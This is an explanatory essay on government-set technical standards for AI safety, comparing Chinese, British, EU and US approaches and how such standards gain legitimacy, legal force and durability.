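# Government-Set Technical Standards for AI Safety: Legitimacy, Durability and Dependence on State Authority

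## What a government-set safety standard is

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or manage something, precise enough that someone else can check whether it was followed. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, and governments have been heavily involved in them. A government-set standard is one that a public authority writes, commissions or formally endorses, whether or not anyone has to follow it. How much good such a standard does over the years depends on its legitimacy and durability. It has legitimacy if the people who work to it, or live with its effects, believe that its author is entitled to set it and that it deserves to be followed. It has durability if it stays in use, and fit for use, after its original sponsors have gone. Both depend partly on how much the standard relies on the state for legal force, money and reputation.

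China's GB/T 45654-2025 is a useful example because it is specific. Two state agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It covers companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to the public. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the details in English.

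Before a company collects training data from a source, it must sample that source. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect it. After collection, the company samples again. To test the finished model, an assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 types of risk listed in an appendix, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks under "socialist core values" and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people grade the model's answers, then draws again and grades the answers with keyword lists or classifier software. Both times, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

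In a separate test of refusals, the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 per cent of another set that it ought to answer, on matters such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by training a model to refuse everything political. Some forty organisations drafted the text, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which must follow it, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

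### Standards, regulations, company policies and tests

UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training course from the UN's trade and development body, explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade separates mandatory product regulations, voluntary product standards, and the procedures for testing a product against either. Under this distinction, China's GB/T 45654 is a standard. The vendor that sells an English copy, under the title *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as "recommended". China also issues compulsory standards. In March 2025, its internet regulator released one on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, together with the regulation it supports, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) reported.

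GB/T 45654 is probably more binding than the label "recommended" suggests, though. Its drafters based it on a 2024 document, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Under that document, providers filing a service with the authorities should run the safety assessment and submit the report. The drafters meant the 2025 standard to support the same filing work, so a company that needs to file has little room to treat it as optional.

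A voluntary standard can also sound mandatory. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) repeatedly uses "shall", which marks a requirement in standards-writing. The government defines "shall" there as "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so these requirements apply only to those who choose to follow the Code.

A committee of interested parties, usually under a private standards body, decides the wording of a consensus standard, whereas a government decides the wording of its own standards. *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998), an instruction to federal agencies from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), distinguished consensus standards from company or de facto standards, "government-unique" standards and standards mandated by law. The circular that replaced it aims, in OMB's words, to "minimize the reliance by agencies" on government-unique standards.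 When OMB proposed the replacement, the Essential Patent Blog listed its criteria for a consensus process as openness, balanced representation, due process, an appeals process and consensus. These are all procedural requirements, so a committee could meet them and still write a bad standard.

A company's own safety policy can be as detailed as a standard, but the company writes it, judges its own compliance and can change it. Standards do draw on such policies. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), cites a 2023 draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

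Testing what a model can do is also different from testing whether it conforms to a standard. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. By May 2026, according to CAISI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that were still unreleased. Developers often give evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that they can see what the model is capable of. A conformity test compares a product with a specification, and under GB/T 45654 the result is either compliant or non-compliant.

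### Writing, commissioning and endorsing

A British code on securing AI systems went through every degree of government involvement in about a year. The UK government wrote the code's thirteen principles itself and published them in January 2025 after a public call for views. It reported that 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the plan and that support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Respondents chose to reply, so the figures are weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

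Respondents also wanted help putting the code into practice. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology therefore commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write an implementation guide, and officials from both the department and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed each version.

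The government then took both documents to ETSI. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) published the code as a technical specification, which breaks the 13 principles into 72 that a company can track individually. It became a full European standard in December, after national standards organisations voted on it. A developer who follows the standard must, for instance, keep an audit trail of the system's design and release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of model components so that others can verify them. A separate ETSI document covers how to assess conformity. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), published in January by the British technology trade association techUK, reported that the UK would soon update its own code to match. The European standard's definition of end-users still mentions what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, a remnant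 of the UK text.

In the European Union, the European Commission asks standards bodies to write a standard, which becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators treat them as complying with the law until someone shows otherwise. US lawmakers have used a looser arrangement, the safe harbour, which gives some legal protection to companies that follow a named standard.

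NIST has written some guidance itself, such as its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but it has also begun using an approach between writing standards and commissioning them. In May 2026 it described a programme of "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with outside participants and then submits to standards committees led by the private sector.

These differences determine who can change the text later. A British minister could have rewritten the January 2025 code on the government's own authority. Changing the European standard requires action by ETSI's committee and, for a full revision, by the national bodies too.

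### What legitimacy means

People who argue about standards use "legitimacy" in three senses and often switch between them. The narrowest is legal validity, which means that the issuing body had the power to issue the standard and followed the required procedure. GB/T 45654 is almost certainly valid in this sense.

Moral justification is harder to get. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper that grades AI governance arrangements, reserves its top mark for rules authorised democratically through a deliberative legislature, for reasons that reasonable people of different convictions could accept. It counts "delegation to non-democratic actors" as a strain. By that standard, many consensus standards look strained, because legislators leave the decision to an unelected committee. GB/T 45654 has a different problem, because its drafters justify including a whole class of risks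 by appealing to socialist core values, which gives a reason only to people who hold those values.

The remaining sense of legitimacy is sociological, and concerns whether the governed believe that the authority is rightful. The German sociologist Max Weber described modern legal rule as resting on people's belief in the propriety of rule-bound institutions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) takes its definition from the political theorist David Beetham, who described legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Beetham himself criticised Weber for treating belief alone as enough, and also looked for conformity to rules, justification in terms that rulers and ruled share, and signs of consent. Still, belief bears most directly on whether a voluntary standard lasts. The psychologist Tom Tyler, on whom Abiri relies, found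 that people comply because they regard authorities and their procedures as proper, and not only because the outcomes suit them.

People can see a decision as legitimate for different reasons. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who took part in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the result works. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, or process legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making is transparent and accountable.

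*From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) applies the scheme to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a privately run standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Anyone can contribute to MCP, which strengthens its input legitimacy, but the foundation that governs it weakens that legitimacy by capping the number of its top-tier members and restricting seats on its board. Developers work in the open, which strengthens process legitimacy, but contributors have few ways to hold the leadership to account for design decisions. Schmidt argues that poor process can "delegitimate both input and output". If she is right, a protocol could become more secure and still lose acceptance because of how its leaders run it. The paper infers this from her theory and does not claim to have observed it in MCP.

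Abiri thinks something like it has already happened to social media. The platforms greatly widened access to speech, but the public still came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules. In his words, "performance doesn't guarantee recognition". I suspect most standards-writers would reply that the comparison only partly applies to technical standards, because billions of people use the platforms and hardly anyone has heard of EN 304 223.

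Ordinarily, only the staff who have to comply with a standard take an interest in it. The wider public starts to care after an accident, when it is too late to give them a say in how the standard was set.

A standard can also be technically good but measure something its audience rejects. An engineer in another country could admire the sampling method in GB/T 45654 and still reject a test that lowers a model's score for "harming the national image".

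Safety standards also have the handicap that their output is hard to see. Anyone can tell whether a plug fits a socket, but nobody can point to an accident that a safety standard prevented. People then have to judge the standard by who wrote it and how, so input and process probably matter more here than they do for plugs.

### Durability, and dependence on the state

The vendor's catalogue lists GB/T 45654 as "Valid", which means only that nobody has withdrawn it. All 31 risks in the standard concern training data and the content a model generates. If the serious harm comes from AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, a company could pass every test in the standard without addressing that harm. The standard would then remain valid but not be durable, because a standard is durable only if people still use it and it still does its job.

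Institutions can also persist in this way. In May 2026, NIST's consortium on AI safety, founded under the Biden administration, got a new scope and a new name without the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders could hardly tell what was lost in the change.

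The reverse also happens. The British code's wording now has a life in a European standard that no longer needs the British government's support.

A standard can depend on a government for its legal force, its resources or its reputation, and it can depend on a government for any one of these without the others. GB/T 45654 draws much of its force from the filing rules around it. If the Chinese government repealed those rules, the text would stay the same, but companies would lose their main reason to run the tests. The UK code had no legal force, but officials wrote it, paid for it and lent it their name. ETSI is a non-profit association registered in France, so its standard does not depend on one government's budget. The standard does have institutional support, because it had to be published or endorsed as a national standard, and any conflicting national standards withdrawn, by 30 September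 2026.

CAISI depends on the state for both its resources and its reputation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. More money would solve the staffing problem but would not answer a critic who thinks the White House can edit the findings.

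### Two views of state backing

Opinion on that reporting arrangement is already divided, as it is on state backing for standards generally. Some people welcome the arrangement because closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding. More broadly, supporters argue that state backing gives a standard reach, because governments can write it into law and contracts, and a public mandate, because somebody answerable to voters stands behind it. Abiri defends the point about mandate, arguing that companies can copy the forms of fair procedure, but "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports ETSI's claim to a related benefit, that formal approval by national standards organisations strengthens its standard's authority across global markets. ETSI's own announcement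 is weak evidence of that.

Critics told the Associated Press that the same closeness could politicise decisions on matters as grave as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. More broadly, they argue that a government-backed standard is tied to whoever governs. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its earlier testing agreements with AI companies to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, which lends the critics some support. The announcement shows that a change of political direction affected the terms of the testing, but it does not show that any result changed, and renegotiation is compatible with honest testing.

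Much of the disagreement is about whether a government can give a standard legal force without also controlling its content. If it can, a standard could keep the wide reach that legal force provides while avoiding most of the politics, and the design of the institution matters more than whether the state is involved. People who think government backing mainly helps expect developers to adopt endorsed standards more readily than unendorsed ones and to keep using them after the government changes. Those who think it mainly harms expect trust in a standard to depend on which party is in office, and they expect companies to drop the standard once the legal pressure ends.

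## How a government document gains force over AI developers

Developers have to follow a technical standard only when something else, such as a regulation, a contract or a court judgment, attaches a consequence to ignoring it. China's filing rules do this for GB/T 45654. Other governments use other means, and the choice of means largely determines whether the officials who give a standard its force also decide what is in it.

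### Compulsory national standards

The most direct method is for the state to write both the duty and the technical detail, as China did for labelling AI-generated content. On 14 March 2025 four agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), issued a regulation called the Labelling Measures. The Measures require companies to label such content, and the compulsory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies how. The State Administration for Market Regulation finalised the standard with TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, according to the law firm briefing *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Both documents took effect in September 2025.

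The standard's foreword, given in English in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, lists the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission as the body that proposed the standard and manages it. That office and the CAC are one organisation under two names, so the same regulator is responsible for both the duty in the Measures and the detail in the standard. The CAC published drafts of both for public comment in September 2024, but it was free to accept or reject the comments. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright described the draft standard at the time as the Measures' "supporting and implementing rule".

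According to Geopolitechs, China's compulsory standards, whose numbers begin with a plain GB, rank almost level with laws and regulations, and compliance staff often find them more useful than the law. For example, Inside Privacy notes that China's regulations on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI already contained labelling requirements, so in 2025 companies mostly gained instructions for meeting them.

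The labelling instructions are specific. A written label must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word for "generated" or "synthesised", although a superscript need only contain "AI". On an image, the lettering must be at an edge or corner, and its height must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. On a video, the label must appear from the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds. An audio file needs either a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm of tones, which is Morse code for "AI".

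Developers must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. The label contains the name or code of the company that generated the content and a unique number for the item, with matching fields for the platform that distributes it. Another field is set to 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects that it is. The last two values presumably exist because much content will reach platforms without a reliable label.

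Taking a screenshot of an image leaves its metadata behind. A watermark embedded in the picture or sound would be harder to strip, but the standard permits watermarks without requiring them. The Measures partly compensate by requiring platforms to verify and preserve labels, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). They also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or concealing a label, or supplying others with tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. Such a ban works only against people the Chinese authorities can find.

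The EU also requires labels on AI-generated content, but it leaves companies far more choice of method than China, which makes companies serving its public use a set format. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required machine-readable marks on generated content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that over 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on marking, which gives them a documented way to show that they comply. A company that doesn't follow the code can choose its own method, but it must still mark its content or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

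### Harmonised standards in the European Union

For the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, a private committee drafts the standards and the European Commission decides whether they have legal effect.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Several EU officials also attend its meetings as "counsellors". They don't draft the text, but they check that it stays in line with the law and point out problems early.

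Once the committee has a mature draft, national members and other interested parties comment on it in an "enquiry", and a formal vote normally follows. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the enquiry went well, they would skip the formal vote on AI standards they were hurrying through and deal with any comments in the next version. They described this as exceptional and temporary, but a mistake that an expert spotted during the enquiry could still end up in the published standard, and companies would then build their compliance around it.

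The Commission reviews each finished standard and adopts a decision to cite it only if the assessment is positive, as it told the European Ombudsman during an investigation into how open and inclusive the process is. An annex matches each legal requirement to the clause that covers it.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to reach that point. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and the start of its legal effect to 14 October. The legal effect began nearly three and a half years after the Commission's original request, which a Council of the EU presentation dates to May 2023.

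A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control its work, setting out, for example, who approves a design change, how staff test it and who monitors the product after sale. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286, describes a standard for setting up, maintaining and improving such a system. Companies cannot rely instead on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, because the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the AI Act and asked for a European text.

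In return, the developer gets the presumption of conformity, which moves the burden of proof to the authorities. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that EN 18286 gives this presumption for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Article 40, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, limits the presumption to the requirements that a standard covers. A company selling recruitment software could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove by other means that its training data are good enough.

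The standards still have large gaps. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which would do much to help a company show that its recruitment software is accurate. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards are late, so the gaps do not yet expose anyone. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. It warns that these dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

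The European Commission writes the request for a standard and controls its citation, but a committee drafts the text. Under the EU's general regulation on standards, the Commission can also withdraw a citation later. The standard would still exist, but companies would lose the legal benefit of following it.

If the committee fails, the Commission can write the rules itself, as "common specifications". The conditions stand in the European Commission's *Article 41*, an online copy of the relevant article. The Commission must already have asked for a standard, and the request must have gone wrong in one of four ways:

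- no European standards body accepted it;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they do too little for fundamental rights;
- they do not match what the Commission asked for.

In addition, there must be no cited standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. If a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take this into account before stepping in, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. The Commission then has to consult the Act's advisory forum and put its own text to a vote by representatives of the member states. The forum is new and elected its first co-chairs at its second meeting, in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

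Under Article 41, a company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission says in its FAQ that the presumption is "unique to harmonised standards", but this is true only in comparison with codes of practice. A company that prefers another technical solution must justify that it is at least equivalent. Common specifications are meant to be temporary, since the Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

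Anyone can check two of the four failures, which are a standards body not accepting a request and missing a deadline. But the Commission itself judges whether a standard does enough to protect fundamental rights. If it were unhappy with a committee's work, it could use that ground to take over the drafting, although it would still need the member states' votes.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

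Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The standards now in preparation deal with high-risk systems, however, and the duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until standards for these models exist.

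Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

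This endorsement is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because it does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities. Instead, the European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* on the Code to concentrate its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the text. To sign, a senior executive sends in a form. A company can leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit for that chapter, and it can withdraw altogether at any time. When the Code is updated, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version, which binds nobody until they do.

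Providers that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act. They must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, what measures they have taken instead. The Commission suggests that they compare these measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, so they may well end up studying the Code closely. The Commission also says they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

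About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list showed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. The list gives no reason for the lower number and does not show whether any company withdrew.

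Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is good evidence that a large American company could say no, but the Commission makes refusal more laborious and decides how much more. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which helped to draft GB/T 45654, are not on the list of signatories either.

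A company's commitments under the Code can change after it signs. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that interprets the Code. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office explained that analysis of how people use a model can form part of the monitoring required after release and feed into the assessment of systemic risk. It also said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses, which consider how much danger a model adds to what is already available, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The Code was not amended, but a signatory that had planned to test a model once before launch and to justify its risks by comparison with a competitor's now had more work to do.

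Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine a model provider for breaking the Act. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, calls the Commission's approach up to then very cooperative. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. In serious enough cases, it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

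The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies, which is more than were listed as signatories of the Code. These companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

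The choice of recipients fits the Commission's promise that openness would mean less trouble. But signatories have still faced questions. In November, according to press reports cited by Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in response. Businesses that build on another company's model can also prompt questions, because the Act gives them a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

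The Code's main weakness is that the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. Three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They said the EU should build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its letters requesting information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

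### Guidance that lawmakers borrow

NIST has no power to fine developers or order them to do anything. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, binds companies only where someone else's rules refer to it.

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under "map", it works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers deciding which to treat and treating them. Each function has categories and subcategories, which describe results and leave the method open. One subcategory under "measure", for example, is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with suggested actions against a dozen risks.

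NIST leaves each organisation to decide whether its security evaluation is adequate. This suits a document that has to serve both a bank and a hospital, but it suits a court or a regulator much less, because two competent people could disagree about whether the same evaluation was adequate. An inspector can check a Chinese image label with a ruler.

A legislature can still use the framework in a safe harbour, for example by making it a defence to have followed it. This leaves NIST's text unchanged but gives companies a legal reason to follow it and, especially, to keep records showing that they did. Lawmakers must then decide how closely a company has to follow the framework to earn the defence. If the test is loose, a company may escape liability just by having written policies, but if it is strict, courts will have to find precise requirements in a document that does not set any.

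State legislators who base a legal defence on a NIST framework also have to decide which edition counts. When GB 45438 cites a document with a date, only that edition applies, and otherwise the latest one does. If a state law refers to the latest version of the framework, NIST can change the terms of the defence by revising its guidance, without a vote in that state. A federal administration that weakened the framework would then weaken the state's law too. If legislators fix the edition, federal revisions can't change the defence, but companies may keep qualifying for it by following advice that NIST has dropped.

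Borrowing requires a suitable text, and NIST is leaving much of the writing on AI agents to industry. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, describes CAISI's support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on how to secure agents and establish their identity. NIST asked for public comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. The initiative's goals include public trust and "cementing U.S. dominance". A state legislator who wants to cite a government text on AI agents may find that the closest available is an industry standard developed with NIST's support.

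Governments also sometimes draw on companies' promises when writing rules. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for advanced models. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that legislators and agencies often base proposed rules on existing industry practice.

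### Government purchasing

An agency that buys AI can write a standard into its tender. The winning bidder is then contractually bound to follow the standard, and the agency can end the contract or claim damages if it does not. The bidder has a strong incentive to pass the same term on to its model supplier, so the standard can reach a developer that never dealt with the government. Arnold & Porter expects that voluntary commitments such as the Accord could become purchasing terms like these and affect the whole AI supply chain.

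Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is a smaller example of how much influence a large customer can have. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligations on private companies and contains no penalties. Arnold & Porter nonetheless advises companies that deal with the government to check the wording of their proposals and filings, because the order says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. If suppliers will change their vocabulary to keep a customer happy, they will probably accept a reasonable safety requirement too, although complying with it would cost them more.

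The order does not require agencies to change existing contracts. A safety term in a signed contract stays in force until it expires or the parties change it, even if the administration that wanted it has left office. Supporters of voluntary standards could give this advantage of contracts more emphasis, although a new administration can leave the term out of the next tender.

Purchasing requirements affect only companies that want government contracts. A developer that earns most of its money from consumers could decide that a demanding tender isn't worth the trouble. Under the OMB circular on consensus standards, an agency that wants to impose its own safety standard will also need a reason for not using a private one.

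### Evidence in court

When someone injured in an accident sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A published standard helps the injured person argue that it did not, because the standard shows that careful people in the field knew of the danger and had a way of dealing with it. A company that followed the standard can cite it in its defence.

Industry practice does not automatically settle a liability case for either side. In the 1932 case of the *T. J. Hooper*, a tugboat that had lost its barge in a storm, the American judge Learned Hand held the owners liable for not giving it a working radio, which would have brought in the weather forecast, even though most other operators did not supply radios either. Hand reasoned that an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but that an entire industry can be careless. An AI developer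 could therefore follow every standard in the field and still be held liable if a judge found that the standards failed to address an obvious danger.

The law firm Arnold & Porter argues that voluntary AI commitments could come to count as prevailing industry standards, and so affect both insurance cover and findings on reasonable care. A signatory that falls short may face claims that breaking its promise was a deceptive practice, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it misled its shareholders about something important. A claimant suing a company that never signed can still cite the commitments as evidence of what careful developers do. These are forecasts, and law firms benefit commercially when clients are cautious. Arnold & Porter lists citation of the Accord by litigants as something to watch for.

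The court route is slow because it starts only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. It can also discourage good record-keeping, since a company that records how it departs from a standard creates evidence that a claimant could use against it. But it depends less on the current government than the other routes do. If NIST withdrew a document, a claimant could still show that developers had read it before the accident.

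### The routes compared

In the table, speed means how soon a document begins to affect a developer.

| Route | Legal force | Speed | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory national standard (China) | Binding on the services it covers | About a year for GB 45438, from public draft to taking effect | Easy for the state, which controls both the regulation and the standard |
| EU harmonised standard | Optional; following it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities | Nearly three and a half years from first request to first citation | Moderate: the Commission can withdraw the citation but cannot rewrite the text |
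| EU common specification | Optional, with the same presumption; companies that choose another solution must justify it | Available only after a request to the standards bodies has failed | Automatic: the Commission must repeal it once it cites a standard on the same point |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional; signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties | About three weeks from publication to the first list of signatories | Easy for a signatory, which can leave at any time, though its duties under the Act remain |
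| Guidance named in a safe-harbour law | A defence, with no duty to follow it | As fast as the legislature | Hard if the law fixes an edition; easy for the agency that writes the guidance if the law follows the latest one |
| Government purchasing | Binding on suppliers by contract | From the next tender | Easy for future tenders, hard for signed contracts |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Persuasive only; the court weighs it | Slow, and only after harm | Hard: a withdrawn document can still show what developers knew |

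## Why firms comply, and what happens when enforcement stops

Fines, contracts and lawsuits give companies a reason to follow technical standards, but companies also follow many standards that nobody enforces. For example, manufacturers cut printer paper to A4 because their customers' printers take that size. Ending enforcement therefore matters much less for standards that companies would still follow for their own benefit.

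### Shared formats and costly precautions

Some standards solve a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by doing the same thing and nobody minds much what it is. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is largely one of these. A developer that abandoned it would cut its models off from the outside tools that use it, so no one needs to enforce its use.

Other standards require work that each company would rather avoid, even if it would like its competitors to do it. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes time and staff, and a company that skips the tests can release its model sooner.

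A single standard can both solve a coordination problem and impose a burden. China's labelling standard requires hidden labels and specifies the fields they contain. The choice of fields is a coordination problem because a platform can read only the formats it knows. The labelling requirement is a burden, particularly for a company whose customers want to pass the output off as their own work. If China stopped enforcing the standard, companies that kept labelling would probably keep the format, but fewer companies would label.

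Formats for recording where content came from, vocabularies for reporting incidents, and methods for AI agents to identify themselves mostly solve coordination problems. Refusal tests like those in GB/T 45654, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), outside evaluation and limits on release mostly burden the firms that adopt them.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. A developer has its own reasons for keeping the weights from competitors. But if thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear most of the harm, so a developer acting only in its own interest would spend too little on security.

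### The state as a focal point

In one experiment, researchers asked people to name a flower, and 35 per cent said "rose". When the researchers promised other people more money for matching an unseen partner's answer, 67 per cent said "rose". These people had worked out which answer their partner would expect them to give. Economists call such an answer a focal point.

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000) argues that a law can create a focal point without punishing anyone. He imagines a road where no custom settles which side to drive on. Drivers do equally well if they all keep left or all keep right, and badly if they mix. The government then announces that drivers should keep left, and everyone knows it will never enforce this. Drivers keep left anyway because each expects the others to, and they don't have to believe that the government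 has any right to tell them.

The experiments McAdams cites support the general mechanism. In a game with three equally good outcomes, a suggestion from the experimenters raised the rate at which players coordinated from 40 to 98 per cent. In a four-player game, a message from one randomly chosen player raised it from 18 to 79 per cent. Neither experiment involved law, and he calls their support for his theory indirect and speculative.

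McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler later tested a harder case, in which the players' interests conflict. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2005) used a game in which each player does best by pressing on while the other gives way, and worst if both press on. Messages from outside the game still influenced the players.

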